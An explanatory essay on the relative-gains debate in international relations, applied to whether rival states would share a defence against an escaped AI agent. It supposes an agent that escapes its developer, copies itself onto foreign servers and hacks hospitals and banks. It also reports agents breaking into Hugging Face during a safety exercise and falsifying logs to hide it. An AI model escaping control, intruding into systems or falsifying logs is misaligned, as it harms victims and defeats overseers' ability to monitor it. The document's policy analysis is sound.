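# Relative gains and dual-use defences among rivals facing a common AI threat

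## Why might rivals refuse to share a defence that would protect them all?

In international relations, the relative-gains problem is a state's reluctance to accept an arrangement that would benefit it because the arrangement would benefit a rival more. The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz, in 1979, and Joseph Grieco, in 1988, wrote the best-known accounts of it. The problem applies to artificial intelligence because an AI system that escapes human control could threaten every country, while most defences against it would also strengthen their owner against other countries. A government that holds such a defence might keep it from a rival even when sharing it would make both safer.

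Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, has escaped from the company that was training it. It copies itself onto servers in two rival states, Norland and Estmark, and breaks into hospitals, banks and power companies to get money and more machines. Neither government controls it, and both are sure it is dangerous. Norland's engineers have built a defensive model that reads through software, finds the flaws the agent uses to get in, and writes fixes. Break-ins are falling in Norland but not in Estmark, and every few weeks the agent gets back into Norland from an Estmark server.

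Norland would be safer from the agent if Estmark had the model too. But attackers can exploit the same flaws that the model finds and repairs, and Estmark's cyber forces would have a tool for finding them. Estmark's software companies could also use the model to write code around the clock. Norland's government has to choose between accepting a greater threat from the agent and making Estmark stronger.

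The example is invented, but parts of it have already happened. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026, then falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. On the other half of the dilemma, Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* lists several uses of AI that are threatening in hostile hands, including attacks through undiscovered software flaws, and judges that neither the United States nor China is likely to give up its own capabilities of this kind.

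### The terms of the problem

The agent in the example is a misaligned AI, meaning that it pursues aims its builders did not intend. An aligned system reliably does what its operator intends, so it matters a great deal to rivals who the operator is. If Estmark's officers got hold of a perfectly aligned model built by Norland, it would do what they wanted, including things Norland would hate. Making AI systems obedient therefore removes the danger of a runaway agent but does not reduce the danger from a hostile neighbour.

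Norland could help Estmark with compute instead of sharing the model. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Norland would face the same problem, because chips that run a defence can later be used to train a weapon. Governments already treat chips as dual-use. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. It also reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made clear that Washington would go on restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

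Norland's model and compute are dual-use defences, meaning they protect against dangerous AI and also strengthen their holder against human rivals. Defences vary a lot in how much they strengthen their holder against rivals. Telling Estmark which server the agent is using this week would give it little it could turn against Norland, whereas handing over the model would protect Estmark but also make it a considerably stronger rival.

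Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the agent does 10 units of damage a year to Estmark but only 4 to Norland, because Norland has the model. If Norland shares the model, its own losses fall to 1, because the agent has fewer places to hide and to return from. Estmark's losses fall to 2, and the model is worth another 4 to its cyber forces and its economy. An absolute gain is what a state gets from an arrangement compared with having no arrangement, which here is 3 for Norland and 12 for Estmark. A relative gain is what a state gets compared with what its rival gets, and here Norland gains 9 less than Estmark.

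A government that looked only at absolute gains would share the model, since 3 is better than nothing. But suppose Norland subtracts half a unit from its own safety for each unit by which Estmark gains more (Grieco put this kind of weighing into a formula). The 9-unit gap then takes away 4.5 units, more than the 3 Norland gains, so Norland refuses to share. In this example, Norland would share only if it subtracted less than a third of a unit for each unit of the gap.

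States may count a neighbour's gain as a loss, and the usual explanation starts from anarchy rather than envy. In this field, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements or protect them, not chaos. A shopkeeper may lose customers when a competitor gets rich, but he does not expect the competitor to attack him, and he could call the police if it happened. Norland has no equivalent of the police, so if Estmark becomes strong and then turns hostile, Norland must cope with whatever strength Estmark has by then, including the part that Norland gave it.

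Waltz concluded that even large absolute gains for both sides will not bring states to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities", in a passage quoted in the Open University's teaching material. A state can have this fear even if its partner is not aggressive. Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that even states content with the world as it is have trouble reaching shared goals when no sovereign stands above them. The security dilemma is that what one state does to protect itself can make another less secure.

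Grieco argued that a state will reject an arrangement, leave it, or sharply limit its part in it if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if this means giving up large absolute gains. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quoted this and thought it too pessimistic. He objected that Grieco had neglected the status quo, meaning what happens to a state if it signs nothing. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it does, but it will still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. Lieshout also pointed out that a state may decline even when it stands to gain more than its partner, because it prefers the status quo.

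Lieshout's objection is serious for Norland. If the agent is a nuisance, Estmark's extra 9 units may well be reason enough to refuse to share the defence. If the agent could bring down both countries, it would be strange for Norland to refuse because of Estmark's share of the benefits. Most of the interesting cases lie between these, where the danger is grave and uncertain and the rival will still be there afterwards.

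### What would count as a coalition

Norland and Estmark can form a coalition against dangerous AI without signing a treaty or ceasing to be rivals. They form one, in the sense used here, as soon as they do something together that makes the agent easier to stop. At a minimum, they could exchange warnings. They could go further and trade methods for testing AI systems before release, or Norland could let Estmark's engineers query the defensive model without giving them a copy. At most, the two would pool their systems and hunt the agent together.

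Before the November summit, Bessent expected the American and Chinese governments to exchange practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech, he said that nobody should harbour illusions about their differences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A study of cooperation between the two countries would therefore have little to examine unless it included narrower arrangements, such as the exchange Bessent described.

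Refusal can also be partial. Norland can withhold the model and still send the server addresses. Asking whether rivals "cooperate" is therefore a bit crude. It is better to ask which defences they hold back and what they lose by doing so.

### Cheating and free riding are different problems

A government may decline to share something with a rival because it is worried about relative gains, because it expects the rival to break its word, or because it resents doing all the work. People tend to assume one of the last two reasons and rarely think of relative gains first. These problems need different remedies, and it is easy to apply the wrong one.

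The first reason is fear of cheating. Suppose Estmark promises to use the model only on its own networks and to hand over its records of the agent's attacks in return. Norland may fear that Estmark will take the model, use it against Norland's ministries, and send no records. The neoliberal institutionalists, whom Grieco (1988) criticises in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, saw this kind of fear as the main obstacle. They held that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy when institutions reduce cheating and uncertainty. One of them, Charles Lipson, whom Grieco quotes in a note, thought that states lack any reliable guarantee that the other side will honour a contract. The natural remedies are inspectors, handing things over in stages so that neither side is ever very exposed, or the prospect of future deals that a cheat would lose.

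Grieco argued that this misreads anarchy. Without a world government, nobody punishes cheating, but there is also nobody to protect a state from a partner that keeps every promise and grows stronger by doing so.

Free riding is a dispute over who pays. Hunting the agent is expensive, and Estmark benefits from a cleaner internet whether or not it helps, so it may let Norland pay. Norland will resent this and may do less than it otherwise would. A fair contribution from Estmark would resolve the dispute.

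Free riding can be distinguished from a worry about relative gains by what a government wants its rival to do. A government that suffers from free riding wants its rival to hire more engineers, buy more machines and build a proper defence of its own, whereas one that worries about relative gains would prefer the rival to have less of all that. Solving one problem can therefore worsen the other. If Norland shames Estmark into building powerful defensive models, Estmark will contribute its share to the defence, but Norland will also face a rival with powerful models.

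A hypothetical case without the other two problems, cheating and free riding, shows how relative gains work alone. The defensive model already exists, and giving Estmark a copy costs Norland practically nothing. Estmark will run it on its own machines at its own expense, and it hands over its attack records on time. An inspector whom both sides trust completely watches every use of the model and certifies every year that Estmark has used it only to repair its own networks. The agent causes less damage in both countries.

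Norland can still have reason to regret the deal. Its intelligence service used to read Estmark's military traffic through flaws that Estmark has now repaired. Estmark's best engineers, who had spent two years fighting the agent, have gone back to building AI systems that compete with Norland's. Estmark's banks have stopped losing money, and some of that money ends up in its defence budget. All these changes follow from Estmark doing what it promised. If Norland's government foresees them and thinks a conflict with Estmark is likely enough, it may refuse the deal even if Estmark would keep it and carrying it out would cost Norland nothing.

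That proves only that such a refusal is possible, not how often it happens or whether it would be wise. It also suggests a test for real cases, which is whether a government would still refuse if inspection were perfect and its costs were fully refunded. Governments seldom face such a clear choice, and they have a motive to obscure it. "We cannot verify what they would do with it" sounds better in public than "we would rather they stayed weak", so officials' public explanations are imperfect evidence of their motives.

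### Two assumptions

The example assumes that Norland and Estmark agree the threat is real, and that the AI does not bargain with either of them.

The scenario assumes that both governments recognise the agent as a real danger and that neither can bargain with it. These assumptions leave fewer possible reasons for a refusal to share. If Estmark's leaders did not believe the agent was real, they would see little use in a defence against it, and if Norland's leaders did not, they would see no benefit in handing one over. Either way the deal would fail, and nobody could tell whether relative gains had played a part. If the agent could offer to leave Norland alone, or to help it against Estmark, Norland might refuse to share because it had a better offer. The game would then have three players, and one of the two defenders might change sides.

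Neither assumption is a prediction. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and this disagreement may prevent more cooperation than concern about relative gains does.

### A present-day illustration

On 26 September 2026, two days after receiving Xi at the White House, President Trump told reporters that he did not want to "integrate" American AI efforts with China's, explaining, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026). Three days later he added that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (Reuters, via KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Earlier in September he had told journalists in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need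 to check AI development*, 2026).

The stated reason in these remarks is the wish to keep the lead. None of them depends on China cheating or failing to contribute its share, which makes them a very clear example of relative-gains reasoning.

Trump's refusal is a much weaker example of Norland's problem. He was talking about joint work on AI in general, and nobody had asked him to hand over a defence against a runaway system. He also does not accept that the threat is real. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on the same day he compared fears about AI to other "hoaxes", including climate change. A president who does not believe in the danger sees little to lose by refusing to share. The refusal was also not total, since the two governments had just agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

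Xi had taken the opposite line at the White House, urging both countries to use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The country that is behind usually has more to gain from pooling, so a government in that position would recommend it even if it cared only about relative gains. Xi's appeal is therefore not evidence that Beijing cares less about its relative position.

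The argument depends partly on how far behind China is. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated that claim half true in January because experts put the American lead in models at a few months, although the lead in chips was commanding. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel after the September summit that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation, VOA reported. When the lead is that short, sharing a single system might give much of it away. Chan, by contrast, thinks Trump has more room to approve talks on AI because he is confident in the American lead. The two views are compatible if the objection to an exchange depends on how much of the lead it would give away, since talks give away very little.

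## What did the dispute over absolute and relative gains establish?

The dispute grew out of a few pages in Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that states with very different governments behave alike because they all exist under anarchy. His theory, known as neorealism, holds that anarchy makes states guard their position against one another, which limits how far they cooperate.

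Waltz explained relative gains through trade. People within a country specialise because they trust that they can buy what they need, as a dentist buys bread instead of growing wheat. Two countries could also get richer by specialising, but each would then rely on the other for goods it might need in a war, and each would have to worry about how they split the gain. According to Waltz, states that feel insecure have to ask "Who will gain more?" and not merely whether both will gain. If one gains twice as much as the other, it can spend the difference on a policy meant to damage or destroy its partner.

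The words "that feel insecure" are easy to overlook, and the later argument lasted longer because many people overlooked them. Waltz was describing how insecurity affects a state. He did not work out how insecure a state must be before who gains more becomes a pressing question, or how large a gap it would accept in return for a gain of its own.

### Keohane's answer: make cheating unattractive

The United States sponsored rules on trade, money and oil after 1945, and many people expected them to decay as its economic dominance faded. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that the rules could outlast that dominance because governments had come to find them useful. In a passage that Grieco cites in the notes to *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Keohane set out to show that the realists' "characteristic pessimism" does not follow from their own assumptions.

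His starting point was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024) gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two sensible players both defect and lose 5 each instead of 1, or 15 instead of 3 over three rounds.

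Playing three times is not enough to sustain cooperation. Both players know that nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both will defect then, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Cooperation can last if they never know which round is the last. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. A player who defects gains 1 in that round but is 4 worse off in every later one. With these payoffs, a one-in-five chance of another round after each one is enough to cancel the gain from defecting.

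Keohane argues that international institutions make real life more like that repeated game. University of Birmingham's *Cooperation in the Contemporary World* defines institutions as shared habits and practices of cooperation, and lists information among the main things they provide. Institutions define what counts as cheating, keep governments meeting, and make it more likely that others will notice and remember a broken promise. One of Keohane's cases was the International Energy Agency, through which oil-importing countries agreed to share supplies in an emergency and told one another about their stocks.

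Keohane assumed that a state judges an outcome by what it gains itself, however well its partner does. That is a fair approximation for a group of oil importers, most of them military allies, but Grieco thought it was wrong about states in general.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". He meant that they care less about climbing above others than about not slipping below them. He wrote this down as

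U = V − k(W − V)

where U is how satisfied a state is with an arrangement, V is what it gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is the sensitivity coefficient, which is how much satisfaction the state loses for each unit by which the partner gains more. Keohane's states have a k of zero, so for them U is just V.

Suppose Norland and Estmark find a smaller deal that gives them 3 and 5 instead of 3 and 12. The gap is now 2, so Norland's satisfaction is 3 − 2k. If k is 1, its satisfaction is 1 and it signs. At 1.5 its satisfaction is zero, and above 1.5 it refuses, even though it would have gained 3. The tipping point is always V, Norland's own gain, divided by the gap. In the more lopsided deal the gap was 9, so the tipping point was a k of only a third.

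Inspections cannot resolve a refusal of this sort, because it is not a prisoner's dilemma. If k is 2, the deal is worth −1 to Norland even if Estmark complies fully. A smaller gap between their gains would help. If Estmark could transfer 1 unit of its gain to Norland, both would have 4, and Norland would accept at any k.

Grieco expected k to be higher towards a long-standing adversary than towards an ally, higher in security than in economics, and higher for a state whose power is declining. He also expected it to rise when a partner can easily turn its gains into capabilities or carry them over from one field to another. But he insisted that k never falls to zero, even between allies.

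Lieshout noticed that the formula is less strict than Grieco's verbal rule, by which a state refuses whenever it expects its partner to gain more. If a deal is worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other, the first state refuses under the verbal rule. Under the formula, with k at 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to that state, so it accepts. Lieshout reasonably counted this discrepancy against Grieco, but the formula is the better of the two. States do sign deals in which somebody else does better, which is hard to reconcile with the verbal rule. The formula allows for such deals and only requires one to say how large k is.

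Grieco's list gives a rough idea of when k is high. It does not explain where the number comes from.

### Powell gets the fear out of cheap force

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) argued that both camps were debating what states want when they should have been looking at the situation states are in. Miller explains the point with an analogy from economics. A firm in a crowded market charges less than a monopolist because of the market it is in, not because it wants profit less. Powell tried the same approach on states. He assumed that they cared only about absolute gains, then asked when they would behave as though they cared about relative gains.

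His model has two stages. States first decide whether to cooperate, and cooperation can leave one with more than the other. Later, either can use force, and whichever gained more is more likely to win. Both sides lose something by fighting. A state that looks ahead will therefore consider what its partner could do with the extra strength, but only because it cares about its own future income.

Suppose the deal gives Norland 3 and Estmark 5. Later, each has an income of 10, and a war would give the winner all 20. If they are equally strong, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so attacking yields 10 on average, minus the cost of the war, which is worse than keeping the peace. But if the deal has raised Estmark's chance of winning to 70 per cent, attacking yields Estmark 14 on average, minus the cost, so it gains by attacking if the war costs less than 4.

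If each side loses 1 by fighting, Estmark expects 13 from attacking and 10 from peace, so it attacks. Norland then expects 5 (6 minus 1) instead of the 10 it would have had in peace. This loss of 5 is larger than the 3 it gained from the deal, so Norland does better to refuse the deal.

If war costs each side 6, Estmark expects 8 from attacking, so it leaves Norland alone. Norland keeps its 3 and has no reason to care that Estmark got 5.

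Norland wants the same things in both cases. Yet someone who watched only its behaviour and fitted Grieco's formula to it would find a k of 2.5 when the cost of war is low and zero when it is high. Powell showed that this sensitivity coefficient results from a state's circumstances, so anyone who knows the cost of force and how the gap affects the chance of winning can work out roughly what it should be.

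The model also shows a weakness in the institutionalists' remedy. Repetition deters cheating because a cheated player can retaliate in the next round. But if cheating makes one state strong enough to conquer the other, there may be no next round. Miller argues that once a player can destroy its opponent, the two are playing a different game.

The model leaves out the ways states use strength short of war. If Estmark's 70 per cent chance lets it extract a port or a trade concession by threats, Norland may suffer from being weaker even without a war. Threats also cost less than wars. A high cost of war therefore reduces the concern about relative gains but does not necessarily remove it.

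### Snidal adds more states

Powell's model includes only two states. Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, asked how far the result depends on that.

The core of his reasoning takes a few lines of algebra. Let a state put a weight r on relative gains and the remaining 1 − r on its own gain, and let it measure its relative gain against the average of all the other states. With only two states, satisfaction is (1 − r)V + r(V − W), which comes to

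V − rW.

This is Grieco's idea with a different parameter, r, which equals k/(1 + k). The tipping point for the 3-and-5 deal was a k of 1.5, which corresponds to an r of 0.6.

Now let there be n states, all equally important to one another, and let Norland and Estmark make their deal as a pair. The other states get nothing from it. The average gain among Norland's rivals is then only W/(n − 1), so Norland's satisfaction is

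V − rW/(n − 1).

The weight on the partner's gain shrinks quickly as n grows. For the deal that gives Norland 3 and Estmark 5, Norland's satisfaction is:

| Number of states | r = 0.7 | r = 1 (cares about nothing but relative gains) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 2 |

With a third state as another rival, Norland takes the deal even if it cares only about its relative position. It falls behind Estmark by 2 but moves ahead of the third state by 3. If it refused, Estmark might make the same deal with the third state, and Norland would be behind both.

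The two-state case is as bad for cooperation as realists feared, and in one respect worse. In Miller's prisoner's dilemma, concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder to sustain even though both players gain equally from it, because a lone defector values the other's loss as well as its own advantage. Players without this concern needed only a 20 per cent chance of another round to sustain cooperation. When the concern, r, is 0.5, they need a 73 per cent chance, and when it is 1, they need certainty. Adding a third state that both care about equally lowers the 73 per cent to 52.

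All this assumes that there was already a temptation to defect. Suppose two governments are choosing a common format for accident reports. Neither would benefit from defecting alone to a format the other cannot read, so a moderate concern about relative gains does much less harm.

Two of the conditions for Snidal's result matter a lot. First, the states must be of similar importance. If two are far more important than the rest, each will compare itself almost entirely with the other, and a world of nearly 200 countries will behave much like a world of two. Second, the deal must be between a few states out of many. If Norland gains 3 from a general agreement and every other state gains 5, its rivals' average gain is 5, the same as if it had one rival, so having more rivals does not reduce its concern about relative gains.

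Adding states to an agreement reduces worry about relative gains but makes cheating harder to notice. Lieshout expected small groups to cooperate more easily because their members notice when somebody fails to perform. Anyone designing an agreement has to decide whether relative gains or cheating is the more serious problem.

### The exchange of 1993

Grieco did not accept that either model had refuted his argument. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) set out their disagreement in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out important sources of sensitivity to relative gains other than the use of force.

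Snidal's central result was that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. He replied to Grieco with a further proof that this result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had objected to. Powell defended trying out different assumptions about states' goals and constraints. Snidal and Powell each described their work as drawing on both realism and neoliberalism.

Grieco's complaint about Powell seems partly right. A government may mind a rival's gains because force can be used with little loss, but also because it fears the coercion mentioned above or is unsure what the rival will want in 20 years. These other reasons still fit easily into Powell's approach, since each is a feature of the situation that someone could add to the model, and none requires a state to resent its neighbour's success as such.

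### What the trade codes showed

Grieco had by then tested his theory on trade in his 1990 book, *Cooperation among Nations*. Tariffs had already come down by the time of the Tokyo Round, a series of world trade talks held from 1973 to 1979, but countries were keeping out foreign goods by other means, such as awkward product standards or buying only from national firms. The talks produced six codes to restrain these practices. Grieco compared how well the codes worked between 1980 and 1987, paying special attention to the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union.

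The codes were a good test because the same governments had signed several at about the same time, so anarchy, which was the same in every case, could not explain differences in the results. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on the book, gives the results code by code. The codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked well. Those on technical standards, government purchasing and anti-dumping duties (extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices) worked moderately well. The code on subsidies worked well on duties against subsidised imports but badly on the subsidies themselves.

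Institutionalist theory does not explain this pattern well. The committees on subsidies and government purchasing met most actively but were among the least effective, although the theory implies that frequent meetings should help. The purchasing code had the fewest members but only mixed success, although small groups should do better. The number of advanced democracies does not explain the difference either, since the subsidies code had as many as the successful code on customs valuation.

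Grieco found that the Community cooperated where it was content with its share of the gains, but resisted deeper cooperation where it expected the Americans to gain more, even in standards and purchasing, where it was already doing well. For instance, it refused to extend the purchasing code to state-owned companies. The United States had few of these, so it would have gained access to European state firms for its exporters while giving little in return.

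But a government with no interest in its relative position might also have refused, simply to get better terms for opening its market. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon explains how such haggling can block a deal. States must first agree on terms and then make sure that everyone keeps to them. If they expect an agreement to last, they have a strong reason not to cheat, as Keohane argued, but also a strong reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with those terms for years. Both sides can hold out for a long time, and an observer will see them quarrelling over who gets more, even though each cares only about its own gains.

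The best evidence for Grieco is probably a dispute over anti-dumping. Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked an agreement to close a loophole because it would have let the Americans and the Community keep their existing systems while forbidding others to set up new ones. It looks as if the three countries preferred weak rules for everyone because they were worried about their relative position, though they may equally have been demanding better terms.

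Grieco's choice of rivals is also odd, because America and Western Europe were allies facing the Soviet Union, and by his own account k should have been low between them. If he found concern about relative gains even there, it must be very widespread, but if he found ordinary hard bargaining, his theory has lost its main test. The record of the codes does not settle which he found.

Miller takes the bargaining view further and holds that all gains are relative, because anything worth fighting over is like a dollar that two people must divide. When India and China reaffirmed the existing state of their disputed border in 1993, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. The argument is persuasive for territory but fits a shared defence less well, since Norland can give Estmark a copy of a program and keep the original. Both can be safer afterwards, though they still have to divide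 the power that comes with the program.

### Trading with the enemy

A harder test is whether states trade with countries they may soon have to fight. Peter Liberman, in *Trading with the Enemy* (1996), examined Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. Britain and Germany kept trading heavily until war broke out in 1914. American companies sold Japan oil until the summer of 1941, a few months before Pearl Harbor. In both cases, fear of the partner's gains did little to stop ordinary commerce. Serious American restrictions came late and covered goods with military uses.

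In *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997), James Morrow used a model, not case studies, to explain why he expected relative gains to block trade only rarely. A state that sees its partner getting richer and arming can spend more on arms itself. In the deal that gives Norland 3 and Estmark 5, suppose Estmark spends its extra 2 on weapons. Norland can match that by spending 2 of its own 3 and still be 1 better off than without the deal. Trade usually enriches a partner slowly enough for the other state to respond in this way.

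Outside ordinary trade, the argument is limited because Norland can match the weapons only if it sees them coming and money can buy an equivalent in time. It would have no time to respond if its partner acquired a new capability overnight. In the deal that gave Estmark 12, matching the whole gap would cost Norland 9, three times what it gained.

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) comes closer to such cases. Mastanduno examined how the United States dealt with Japan, an ally but a formidable competitor, over a jointly developed fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Washington acted to protect its position in aircraft and satellites but not in television, although people in government and industry had raised much the same worry there. Concern about relative gains can therefore exist within a government without determining its policy, which is a problem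 for theories that treat a state as a single rational decision-maker.

### What voters want

Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether individuals care about relative gains. In *The Impact of In-Group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim asked a sample of Americans about trade policies, randomly varying who was said to gain or lose at home and in the partner country. They could therefore attribute differences in support to the gains and losses described.

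People cared more about Americans than about foreigners. Some of those who saw trade as a competition between countries preferred a policy that helped America and hurt its trading partner to one that helped both, so they counted the partner's gain as a loss rather than just giving it less weight.

This result challenges Powell's argument, because a sense of rivalry was enough to make people care about relative gains without having to calculate whether the partner might attack. For some people, then, k seems to be partly a matter of taste, and it may stay high even when force is expensive. But respondents gave up nothing by answering, and the question was about trade, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same people would give up their own protection to keep a rival unprotected. The results still suggest that a leader who shares something valuable with a rival may have to answer to voters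 who dislike the rival's gain for its own sake.

### A concern that comes and goes

By the mid-1990s, few of the participants still defended the simple positions that textbooks assign to them. Most scholars came to accept that states sometimes care a great deal about relative gains and sometimes hardly at all, and that the conditions that make the difference can be identified in advance. Miller quotes Keohane and Lisa Martin's 1995 claim that institutionalist theory shows "under what conditions realist propositions are valid". He is unimpressed and thinks a realist could have written much the same thing, but that similarity is a sign of how far the two rival schools had converged by then.

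Anarchy alone cannot explain the variation. Oye (1985) observed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that the same absence of central authority has accompanied both arms races and arms control. The models and cases suggest that a government has most reason to worry about a gap in gains when it expects a conflict with its partner, when force can be used or threatened with little loss, and when the partner can turn the gain into strength faster than anyone can respond. It has less reason to worry when there are several other rivals of similar power.

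These conditions leave two practical difficulties, one of which is measurement. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) points out that absolute gains are in principle measurable, while relative gains are harder to assess. Norland may know fairly well what a deal is worth to itself but only be able to guess what it is worth to Estmark, and if Norland's government is nervous, it will guess high.

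The other difficulty is that k can explain any outcome if one chooses its value afterwards. A realist can say that k was low whenever two states cooperate and high whenever they refuse. To avoid this, one has to estimate k from the cost of force, the speed of conversion and the number of rivals before looking at what the governments did.

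## How does a common threat change the calculation?

Grieco expected a state to mind its partner's gains less when the partner is an ally. The political scientist Joanne Gowa thought a state should welcome an ally's gains. In *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989), she started from the fact that trade lets a country produce the same goods with fewer people and less money, so its government can put the savings into its armed forces. Those forces help to protect a trading partner that is an ally and threaten one that is an adversary. This effect of an exchange on a state's safety, through the power it adds to the partner, is called a security externality. Private traders have little reason to consider it, but their governments do.

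Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested the idea in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using data on trade between major powers over the 80 years from 1905. Allies traded substantially more with each other than other pairs of countries, and the difference was larger when there were two superpowers than when there were several great powers. Gowa's explanation was that an ally in a two-bloc world has no real alternative to its alliance, so the strength a state adds to it will probably stay on that state's side.

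*Defense Pacts and International Trade* finds that, among major powers between 1885 and 1990, alliances were associated with higher trade only when members promised to fight for each other, not when they promised just neutrality, non-aggression or consultation. This makes it less likely that allies trade more merely because friendly governments tend to sign both alliances and trade deals. Friendly governments sign the weaker pacts too, so friendliness alone should have raised trade there as well.

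Estmark is Norland's ally against the escaped agent and its adversary in everything else, and a copy of Norland's defensive model would make it stronger in both roles. An ordinary ally's strength is useful only if the ally keeps its promise to fight. Norland needs no such promise from Estmark, which will repair its own hospitals and banks because the agent is attacking them. Those repairs will leave the agent with fewer servers from which to get back into Norland. But once the agent is gone, Estmark will no longer be useful as an ally and will still have the model.

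### Giving up part of a future that may not arrive

A small calculation with invented numbers can show how these two effects weigh against each other.

Suppose the agent can now permanently take control from both governments. If humans keep control, Norland and Estmark divide everything they value, worth 100 units in total, in proportion to their power. Norland gets 60 units if it keeps the defence to itself and 50 if it shares it. If the agent takes over, both states get nothing. Sharing the defence lowers the chance of a takeover from p0 to p1.

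Norland can then expect (1 − p0) × 60 if it refuses and (1 − p1) × 50 if it shares. It shares only if

(1 − p1) / (1 − p0) > 60 / 50

The left side is how many times more likely human control becomes, and the right side is how many times larger Norland's share would be if it refused. In this example, the chance of keeping control has to rise by more than a fifth.

| Risk of takeover | Norland if it refuses | Norland if it shares | Norland's choice | Estmark without the defence | Estmark with it |
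|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls from 10% to 0 | 54 | 50 | refuses | 36 | 50 |
| falls from 30% to 10% | 42 | 45 | shares | 28 | 45 |
| falls from 30% to 20% | 42 | 40 | refuses | 28 | 40 |

Norland cares only about its own future in this example, as states do in Powell's model, so the example doesn't need Grieco's k. Norland still refuses to share in two cases. The refusal at 10 per cent is more striking, because sharing would end the danger completely. But Norland already has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, and removing the remaining risk is not worth giving up a sixth of its position.

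Norland will share a defence only if doing so reduces the risk by more than a fifth of Norland's existing chance of keeping control, or 0.2 × (1 − p0). When the risk is 30 per cent, sharing has to remove more than 14 percentage points. At 50 per cent it has to remove more than 10 points, and at 80 per cent more than 4. Below about 17 per cent, even a perfect defence is not enough, because the required reduction is larger than the whole risk. A growing threat therefore makes sharing more attractive, both because there is more risk to remove and because a lead over Estmark is worth less when neither country is likely to keep control.

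This is roughly what Lieshout's objection to Grieco implies, but the threshold is troubling. A 10 per cent chance of permanently losing control is an appalling risk by any normal standard, yet Norland would be acting sensibly, given its own priorities, in refusing to remove it. If the risk grows over time, Norland may also start to share only once the agent has become much harder to stop.

The weaker state is no more willing to share, because the same 10 units are a larger portion of what it has. If Estmark had the defence and sharing it cut Estmark's part from 40 to 30, Estmark would agree only if sharing raised the chance of keeping control by more than a third.

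The calculation depends heavily on how much power the defence transfers. If Norland sends only the addresses of the servers the agent is using, its share of power might fall from 60 to 59. With a 10 per cent risk, sending them would then need to cut the risk by only about 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. It can therefore make sense for a state to share part of a defence and refuse the rest.

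Norland's refusal to share at a 10 per cent risk is also wasteful. Together, the two countries could expect 90 units without sharing and 100 with it. Norland would lose 4 and Estmark would gain 14, so any payment from Estmark of between 4 and 14 units would leave both better off. Such a payment exists whenever sharing lowers the risk, because lower risk raises the expected total.

Norland may not be able to trust Estmark to pay. Once Estmark has the model, it is as strong as Norland and can stop paying. If Estmark pays first, Norland can take the payment and keep the model. This brings back the fear of broken promises, which Grieco wanted to separate from relative gains. Whether governments can make such payments credible depends on how they design their agreements.

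### How much depends on the assumptions?

The example treats the two countries' future as a fixed sum divided according to their power. That is the harshest assumption about rivalry, and the results change quickly without it. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and shows what Norland can expect if it shares and if it refuses.

| Assumption | Risk 10% to 0 | Risk 30% to 10% | Risk 30% to 20% |
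|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 54 or 50: refuses | 42 or 45: shares | 42 or 40: refuses |
| Power divides only 40 of the 100 units | 48.6 or 50: shares | 37.8 or 45: shares | 37.8 or 40: shares |
| Sharing raises the total to 110 | 54 or 55: shares | 42 or 49.5: shares | 42 or 44: shares |
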